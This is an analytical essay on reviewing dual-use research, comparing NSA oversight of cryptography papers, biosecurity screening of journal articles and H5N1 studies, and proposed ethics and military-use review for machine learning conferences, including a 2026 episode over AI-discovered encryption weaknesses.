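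This review failed on the most important grant, an earlier proposal from Rivest that the NSA had approved. Rivest used the money to help develop RSA, an influential encryption system. According to an internal NSA history, the proposal's wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The reviewers were among the world's best cryptographers, and they were reading the proposal specifically for security risks. Ethics reviewers at a machine learning conference are much less likely to recognise the military value of a general training method.

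### Voluntary review

An internal panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers to cooperate. He first tried for a law, but Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer security controls on trade. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group, which had not sought security clearances for its members, rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed.

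Instead they proposed a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. Authors who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the process. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

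By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and judged that two had implications for national security. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction but doesn't say what changed in the papers. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. Some presumably came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which routinely sent its cryptography results to the NSA and to outside colleagues at the same time.

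Two papers in 46, or about 4%, may mean that dangerous papers were rare, or that authors with the most sensitive results did not submit them. The NSA worried about the second possibility, especially that a "blockbuster" paper would be published without review. It also disliked reviewing papers that were already under journal review, because copies were already circulating.

The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. A small group of colleagues could send their papers to one agency, but banks, software companies and phone makers also needed encryption. By then the NSA had turned to funding and technical standards, where it had more control. It had already persuaded IBM to shorten the key of a standard cipher from 64 bits to 56, making it easier to break.

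Inman later concluded that he had overestimated the danger. Foreign governments took up the new methods more slowly than he had expected, and he came to worry more about weak encryption in American companies. When asked if he would decide the same way again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available. The NSA was good at recognising technically important papers but did poorly at predicting their overall effect on security.

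### The 1985 directive

Export law remained a threat after the voluntary scheme began. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes officials using export law to restrict academic talks at open meetings in the US, because foreigners in the audience might in effect "export" what they heard.

Wallerstein wrote his account for a National Academies panel on scientific secrecy, which recommended in 1982 that the government leave nearly all university research alone. The panel accepted limited controls only on a technology that met four conditions:

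- It was developing fast, with a short path from basic science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or was a dual-use technology involving production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The US was the only source, or other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Much of today's machine learning would meet the first condition, and the targeting paper would meet the second. But almost no paper at an international conference would meet the fourth, because Chinese laboratories publish heavily in the same field.

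President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Officials who think national security requires control should classify the research. They may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified research unless a statute allows it.

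Under this directive, an agency that funds the drone tracker can't demand changes to an unclassified paper just because the result worries its officials. Agencies can still decline to fund a project, and researchers can still accept contracts with publication limits, which take the work outside the definition. The directive also doesn't bind conference organisers or prevent the NSA from making informal requests.

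### December 2026

In October and November 2026 the NSA apparently asked for a large one. AI companies had been testing whether their models could find weaknesses in encryption and, for a while, published some of the results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a new signature scheme and a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

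In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

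The New York Times reported the next day that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that neither company had confirmed or denied the request. A Reuters story carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) also named Google. According to its two anonymous sources, Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google had nearly stopped such work in November.

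Reuters' sources also described possible rules, including requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography in the AI industry and giving the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA denied slowing AI, as Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Both accounts may be true, since a general denial does not rule out a request to pause one line of research.

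On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet and had reported them to the government. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

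The day before, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, had argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people were confusing careful disclosure with slowing research. She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because their owners need time to replace them. She opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it, and mathematicians abroad can make the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard among cryptographers, and OpenAI and Anthropic cited it in their statement.

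OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the government on who should decide, calling encryption "a little bit of special case" because the state has such a strong interest in it. The argument for a pause is that a finding can leak or be stolen, and VandeHei reports that officials feared China would steal it. But a pause also gives competitors time to catch up. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those figures apply to cryptography, the pause had already used up most of the lead it was meant to protect.

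NSDD-189 offers the companies little protection because it covers federally funded work, and they pay for this research themselves. The NSA would also have fewer people to deal with than in 1977, when academics could give a hundred talks before it read a paper. In 2026 it could reach much of the most advanced work by contacting three companies.

Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that Anthropic now bars customers from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company concedes that its safeguards may block legitimate work, including the design of new ciphers, but expects them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, fears that such limits could give the NSA the control over independent research that the agency has sought for half a century. This is a prediction, made within days of the announcement.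 Unlike conference rules, though, a restriction on the tool takes effect before anyone has written a paper.

### Biology journals after 2003

Mathematicians saw the NSA's review scheme as a loss of innocence. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* compares it with what Los Alamos did to physicists, and with the rules on genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health introduced for biologists in 1976. Those rules governed experiments, and biologists did not start screening manuscripts for security risks until after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001.

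In a joint statement in February 2003, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals agreed that an editor might sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefit to society, and should then ask for changes or decline to publish it. They did not define harm or set up a shared panel.

The best-known count is from 2002, when the American Society for Microbiology's journals received 13,929 manuscripts and specially screened 313 that dealt with microbes or toxins on the government's list of dangerous agents. The society's full publications board looked further at two of them. The list therefore narrowed the manuscripts to about 2%, and the specialists found almost nothing to question in those. As in cryptography, nobody can tell from these counts how many authors had left out sensitive details before submitting.

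Few biomedical journals had a written policy on dual-use research when David Resnik and colleagues surveyed them for a study published in 2011. Of the 155 that replied, about 8% had one, and about 6% had handled a dual-use paper in the previous five years.

Officials sometimes intervened, without much success. In 2005 the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply. The academy delayed the paper by about a month, met with officials, and then published it.

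### The H5N1 papers

The hardest case began in 2011, when two separate teams submitted papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*. Both had US government funding.

The US government referred both papers to its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The authors and editors reluctantly began to prepare shorter versions. In January flu researchers around the world agreed to a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to about a year.

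The plan depended on sending the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, and nobody found a workable way to do that. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the board read revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

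The Dutch government separately insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and got one. Meyer had made a similar claim about cryptography in 1977, but no government acted on it then.

The board had the expertise that conferences lack, but it reached opposite conclusions about the same research within four months. Its review delayed publication, but Fouchier had already presented his results at a scientific meeting in September 2011, before the board gave any advice. By the time an outside panel sees a finished paper, the people who worked on it, funded it or heard a talk about it already know the main result.

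### From papers to grants

US officials drew that lesson quickly. In March 2012, as the board was meeting, the government told its agencies to look for risky projects in the research they funded. The policy listed 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making a microbe more transmissible. A second policy, from 2014, made universities check their own federally funded work against the same list. Researchers would then plan during the project how to reduce the risks, including how to communicate their results.

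In May 2024 the White House science office announced a broader policy, which covered more agents and combined these rules with separate ones for germs that could cause a pandemic. The day before it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a pathogen more harmful or contagious, until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so laboratories faced strong penalties without a clear definition of what would trigger them.

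### How far the comparison holds

| | Cryptography | Biology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of concerns | Secret in 1977; later, research areas the NSA chose | 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment from 2012 | General examples of harm |
| Expert body | The NSA | Federal board, funders and university committees | Ethics reviewers, rarely expert in defence |
| Timing | Grant proposal or journal submission | Journal submission, then also during the project | Conference submission, often after a preprint |
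| Force | Voluntary for papers; secrecy orders for patents | Loss of federal funding | Rejection |

Wallerstein warned in 1982 that cryptography was an unusual field because it had a few dozen researchers, few problem papers, and one agency that both understood the work and used it. Machine learning has none of these features, and ICML 2026 alone had 24,661 submissions.

The number of papers may be manageable. If a screening list cut ICML's submissions to 2%, as at the microbiology journals, about 550 would remain. ICML's 56 ethics reviewers could read about half of those at five papers each, so the conference would need roughly twice as many reviewers. Writing the list is much harder because no single word reveals a military use, whereas a microbiologist can hardly publish on anthrax without naming it.

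Biologists need special laboratories, samples and usually grants, so a funder can stop a dangerous project before it starts, but many machine learning projects need only a computer and public data. Where a funder could stop military-relevant work, it may well be a defence ministry, which is unlikely to object to military uses.

The NSA and the biosecurity board had a different purpose, which was to keep dangerous knowledge from enemies and criminals. A security reviewer at the Pentagon might ask the targeting group to withhold its error rates while encouraging the army to buy the system. The same reviewer would have no reason to flag the drone tracker if only American forces were likely to use it. An author worried about any military use, or a citizen who wants to know what universities build for armies, would learn less from this kind of screening than from an honest impact statement.

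## What stronger rules have been proposed, and would they work?

NeurIPS authors can answer every checklist question truthfully without considering armed forces, so the simplest reform would be to add a question about military use. Other reformers want to search for military-relevant papers with software, have ethics flags follow a paper from one conference to the next, or set up committees that can stop a university from handing its research to an army. Researchers also disagree about whether military work is wrong, which affects what they want from these rules.

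### A question about military use

Sahoo and colleagues propose adding a "dual-use and governance" field to conference submission forms. Authors would list the military applications they can foresee, when they object to deployment, and the conditions they recommend for use. Readers would see the conditions with the paper, and websites that host code and models would store them in a machine-readable format.

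The best argument for the field is that it makes military use harder to leave out. At present the drone group can write a paragraph on privacy alone. If a form asked whether armed forces could use the tracker, the group would have to take a few minutes to write either yes or an answer that a reviewer could easily see was wrong.

Researchers who develop general methods would mostly fill the field with boilerplate. A bigger problem is that if 20,000 groups honestly listed the military applications of their work and the conference published the lists, arms makers would have a free index of useful research. The NSA faced the same dilemma over its sensitive topics in the 1970s. Organisers could show the answers only to ethics reviewers, but then the public would learn nothing from them.

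Asking authors for facts instead of predictions would ease both problems. Authors know whether a defence agency funded their work or has approached them about using it, and whether their method detects or tracks people or vehicles from the air. Their answers would give an army few new ideas. These questions would still miss cases like ChatBIT, where military researchers adapted a model without its developer's involvement.

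The conditions of use are the weakest part of the proposal. ChatBIT's developers ignored a full licence, so they would have been unlikely to follow conditions stated in a line of metadata. The conditions might still restrain companies whose lawyers check licence terms.

### The security conferences' ethics page

Computer security conferences already require authors to write more about ethics than machine learning conferences do. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Only two, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, require a separate ethics section in every paper. Two others give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. None of the six requires every author to discuss dual use.

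The strictest rules are those of USENIX, an association for computing professionals, for its August 2026 security symposium. Authors had to add an appendix called "Ethical Considerations", up to a page long and excluded from the 13-page limit. It had to identify the people the work affected and analyse the consequences for them, or justify another approach. According to Happe and Cito, authors had to describe mitigations or list the risks they had left unmitigated, and explain why they went ahead. Authors also had to attest that their plans after publication were ethical. The chairs could reject a paper unread if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named.

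Analysing who is affected works fairly well for research with military uses. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that authors often neglect ethics because they don't realise what their work might lead to, and listing the people affected is a good way to make them think about it. The drone group would start with hikers and rescuers, and might then think of people living under the flight path and anyone a soldier wanted to follow.

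But authors can leave out affected parties who are awkward to discuss. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers on hacking agents and found that only 17 (31%) included attackers among the affected parties, although attackers are the obvious people to misuse a hacking tool. Only four papers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision. Authors may do better under the new rules.

The main objection is that chairs can check whether a page exists much more easily than whether anyone reduced a risk. Happe and Cito propose that organisers ask "what concrete steps prevent it, and what residual harm is accepted?" For the drone tracker, a good answer might be that the group gives the weights only to rescue services and accepts that a skilled army could rebuild them from the paper.

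Machine learning conferences should be more careful about copying USENIX's rule on openness. Authors had to share their code and data with reviewers at submission, and acceptance depended on keeping that material public. They could withhold material if they explained why, for example to stop attackers from using a method before defences were ready. Military use has no similar point at which defences are ready, so authors would find it harder to justify withholding code because of it.

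### Screening every paper by computer

Organisers could have a language model check every submission for military relevance instead of relying on authors to disclose it. The model could read 20,000 papers in a few days and would not skip the check, as a reviewer busy with the proofs might, but the number of false alarms would be a problem.

NeurIPS 2025 had 21,575 submissions. The other figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 1% of the papers, about 216, are military-relevant, and the program catches 80% of them. It would find 173 and miss 43. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 21,359 papers, it would add 1,068 false alarms, and only 173 of its 1,241 flags, about one in seven, would be correct.

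If two ethics reviewers read each flagged paper and each reviewer takes five papers, the conference needs about 500 of them. In 2023, 396 people answered NeurIPS's call for ethics reviewers. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Military-relevant share | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 173 | 1,068 | 496 |
| 1% | 1% | 173 | 214 | 155 |
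| 5% | 5% | 863 | 1,025 | 755 |

The 1% figure is a guess. ICLR's reviewers flagged 5.6% of papers in 2026 for ethical concerns of any kind, so 1% for military use alone is not absurd. But the share depends on how military use is defined, and a broad definition would include much of computer vision.

A quick human check of the flagged papers would greatly reduce the scheme's workload. Checking 1,241 papers for five minutes each would take about 103 hours, or just over a working day each for a dozen people. If they threw out nine in ten false alarms and kept every correct flag, about 280 papers would remain, which would need about 112 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS recruited nearly that many in 2021, but they also had to cover every other ethical problem.

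Even the crude version might find far more papers than unaided reviewers do, since a committee at NeurIPS 2021 may have caught only about one in seven of those that deserved an ethics flag. But there is no evidence that a program could reach 80% on military use. It would probably catch the targeting paper and, with good instructions, the drone tracker. It would fail on general methods, as people do.

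Authors would also have reasonable objections about confidentiality. *AI-assisted peer review* treats it as the chief ethical risk, because a reviewer who uploads an unpublished manuscript to a commercial model loses control over where it goes. The US National Institutes of Health banned generative AI from its grant reviews in June 2023 for this reason. A conference could largely avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

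In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,385 participants in recent machine learning conferences and found that 56% opposed official reviews written by AI. AI screening might be easier to accept, because people would still judge the papers.

### Flags that follow a paper

Even a correct ethics flag achieves little if the next conference is not told about it. Nishi and colleagues found that most authors whose papers were rejected left the flagged research unchanged. They propose that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, stating the type of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would assess the concern, while the ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier review, its scores or the name of the conference.

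There is a strong case for requiring authors to report earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, because committees notice such different things. Suppose that each committee has a one-in-seven chance of flagging a particular problem, and that a group submits its paper to three conferences in turn. The rule would raise the third committee's chance of knowing about the problem from 14% to 37%, because it would also learn of any earlier flags. For a subtler problem, the chance might rise from 5% to 14%. These figures assume that the committees judge independently and the authors are honest.

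Many researchers fear that a paper's history will prejudice reviewers. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, 41% ranked bias against resubmissions as the most important effect of publishing rejected papers and their reviews. Of 411 people who explained why they sometimes avoid conferences that publish them, 235 cited this bias. Nishi and colleagues' design addresses much of this concern because the people who score the paper would not know about the flag.

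False alarms are harder to deal with. If about a third of flags are mistaken, as at NeurIPS in 2021, many authors would have to defend themselves against the same mistaken flag at every conference. An ethics reviewer could prevent this by clearing the flag permanently, but the conferences would need a shared record. They would also need that record to catch dishonest authors, because NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only with the authors' permission.

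The rule would also add work. About three quarters of ICLR's flagged papers are not accepted, so its 1,100 flags in 2026 would leave roughly 800 author groups with something to disclose, more than the number of papers flagged at NeurIPS in 2023.

### Reviewing a project before it starts

Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to require a short ethics submission early in a project, before authors may submit the full paper. A reviewer could then question the drone group's choice of data while the group was still choosing it. But researchers often don't know a year ahead which conference they will aim for, and they would have to show unfinished ideas to possible competitors. Conferences that can barely staff one ethics review would also have to run a second.

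Funders are better placed than conferences to review risks, because they read proposals before the work begins. Stanford tried this with its Ethics and Society Review, which began in spring 2020 with 41 grants that Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, had recommended for funding. Applicants wrote a page or more on the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, and the institute released the money only after the review was complete.

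Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report on the first year of Stanford University's Ethics & Society Review. The panel asked for a further response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and in the end supported all 41. In a survey of the small-grant researchers, 58% of respondents felt that the process had influenced their project's design. That figure is uncertain because researchers from only 23 projects responded (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%).

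Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a smaller effect. Four could name something concrete they had changed. One of them had reorganised a project on smart buildings around privacy, and another had changed how their project handled privacy and dual use. Six were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Another had already collected the data, but thought the panel's comments might otherwise have changed the project.

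The people who ran the review also evaluated it, although outsiders conducted the interviews. Some researchers had applied partly because they liked the ethics requirement. Still, four in 16 is a respectable result for a review that involved only a page of writing and some comments from colleagues.

The study has unusually direct evidence on dual use, which it defines as people co-opting a technology for harmful purposes. Applicants raised it in ten of the 35 small proposals, and the panel raised dual-use concerns that the applicants had not named in eight of the 35. Outside readers therefore seem to have found almost as many cases as the applicants did.

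In one case, a group planning to analyse satellite and aerial data for environmental purposes warned that military and intelligence agencies in authoritarian states could use its models for mass surveillance. The group thought the added risk was small, because such states could already gather the data they needed, and promised to work only on environmental applications. The panel objected that naming a misuse does nothing to prevent it, and questioned whether those states had better data. It welcomed a plan for a companion model for forensic use and approved the project without asking for a reply.

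The military use came up early in the process, but the panel didn't insist on a safeguard. The applicants worried only about authoritarian governments, so it's unclear from the published account whether anyone asked about the American armed forces.

Other funders would have to want this kind of review. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* notes that agencies such as the US National Science Foundation ask applicants mainly about public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* proposes that funders require a statement on ethical risks and recruit reviewers able to judge it. A defence ministry could adopt the same procedure, but it would be unlikely to reject a targeting system because of its military uses. Universities would have to review defence grants themselves.

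### A veto over transfer

Sahoo and colleagues' main proposal is a committee that could stop a university from passing its research to an army or contractor. It would act when the university accepts a defence grant, licenses a technology or releases code. Its veto would cover transfer and deployment but leave researchers free to investigate and publish.

In their sample charter, the committee has eight members: three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two representatives of affected communities and a lawyer. Five votes can block a transfer. In their more detailed procedure for defence grants, a committee that reaches no decision within 30 days is treated as having given permission. Researchers can appeal, and the committee reconsiders every veto annually. Licences would require companies to report each year on how they use the technology and to allow audits.

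The strongest argument for a veto comes from fields that already have one. Institutional review boards can forbid an experiment on people, and governments can refuse an export licence. Sahoo and colleagues also cite nuclear inspections, but concede that the number of nuclear-armed states has still risen from five to nine. Their mathematical model does not strengthen the argument, because it assumes that responsibility is fully enforced wherever a veto exists.

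To address the objection that governments could capture such a committee and use it to suppress inconvenient research, they propose keeping its powers narrow, publishing its decisions and limiting how long they last. But narrow powers also let a lot of research through. Under their example rule for autonomous systems, the committee may act only if the research applies directly to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and there is further evidence, such as defence funding or an explicit discussion of weapons in the paper.

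The three invented papers would probably all pass. The targeting system ranks vehicles for attack, but a soldier decides whether to fire, so its authors could say a human remains in control. The rule exempts work with a clear civilian purpose, such as the drone tracker, unless there is evidence of military diversion. The cheaper way to adapt language models is too general for the rule to cover. A broader rule would cover more papers, but it would also give a hostile government more it could use.

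The exemption for publication leaves another gap. A committee could stop the university from licensing the drone tracker to an arms maker, but the company's engineers could still read the paper and rebuild the tracker. Sahoo and colleagues are inconsistent about this exemption, since their sample grant condition would have a committee review research on autonomous systems before publication. That review would close part of the gap, but it would be much closer to censorship.

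A veto would work best where an army needs the university's continued help, for example under a contract to maintain a system or train soldiers on it. It also depends on universities giving up income, which Sahoo and colleagues expect them to resist. A university that gets a large share of its research money from the Pentagon, as Carnegie Mellon does, would have a lot to lose.

### Is military research wrong?

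Some researchers want these rules to reduce military work, while others want to make that work safer or want to be left alone. *AI for Peace*, by Garcia, Impett and colleagues, describes a workshop at ICLR 2026 on how armies adapt machine learning, possibly without its inventors' knowledge or consent. The workshop is committed to preventing harm without violence, so it bans papers promoting military AI. Alexandra Volokhova, who has urged researchers to refuse military money, is helping to organise its successor at NeurIPS 2026.

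The AI for Peace Workshop's disclosure rule is stricter than that of the main conferences. Its call for papers required authors to declare all their funding when they submitted, and reviewers knew who the authors were. The organisers also let authors publish anonymously because the subject is sensitive.

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US, want researchers to get more involved with the military. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they argue that treaties have reduced past dangers but diplomats lack the tools to apply them to AI. Their best example is a treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another, the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement exists for AI systems, and Fujimoto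 and Benz think that people who understand the models will have to invent one.

They concede that it may be too early for AI treaties and suggest that governments start by sharing information. Disclosure would help with that, but a ban on all military research would not, because researchers can't learn to inspect targeting systems if nobody may publish on them.

Plain defences of military research are harder to find in the machine learning literature, although CSET's 2020 survey suggests that many AI professionals accept it. The Pentagon considers it legitimate, and its rules on autonomous weapons require appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College is more critical of those rules but does not reject military AI. With Simmons-Edler and colleagues, he calls for bans on AI that launches nuclear weapons or commands soldiers, and for international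 standards to ensure that other AI weapons identify targets reliably. On that view, a targeting paper that reports its error rates honestly is useful, and a conference that rejected it would make weapons testing worse.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want universities to disclose military funding, and suggest boards to review the military implications of AI projects. They propose this partly because they fear that, as the gap between civilian and military AI narrows, governments will restrict what researchers may publish and where they may travel.

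Others object to governments or politics shaping review, as George Davida did in cryptography and Tan Zhi Xuan did over NeurIPS's sanctions rule. A military-use rule could cause similar disputes, since a reviewer might flag a targeting paper from a country whose war they oppose but not a similar one from an ally. Critics may also keep quiet, because about a third of reviewers in a survey by Rao and colleagues feared being identified once a conference released their reviews.

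Hiding the authors' country would reduce this bias, but ethics reviewers need to know who funded a project, and the name of a defence ministry reveals the country. Program chairs could tell reviewers only that a defence body funded the work, without naming it.
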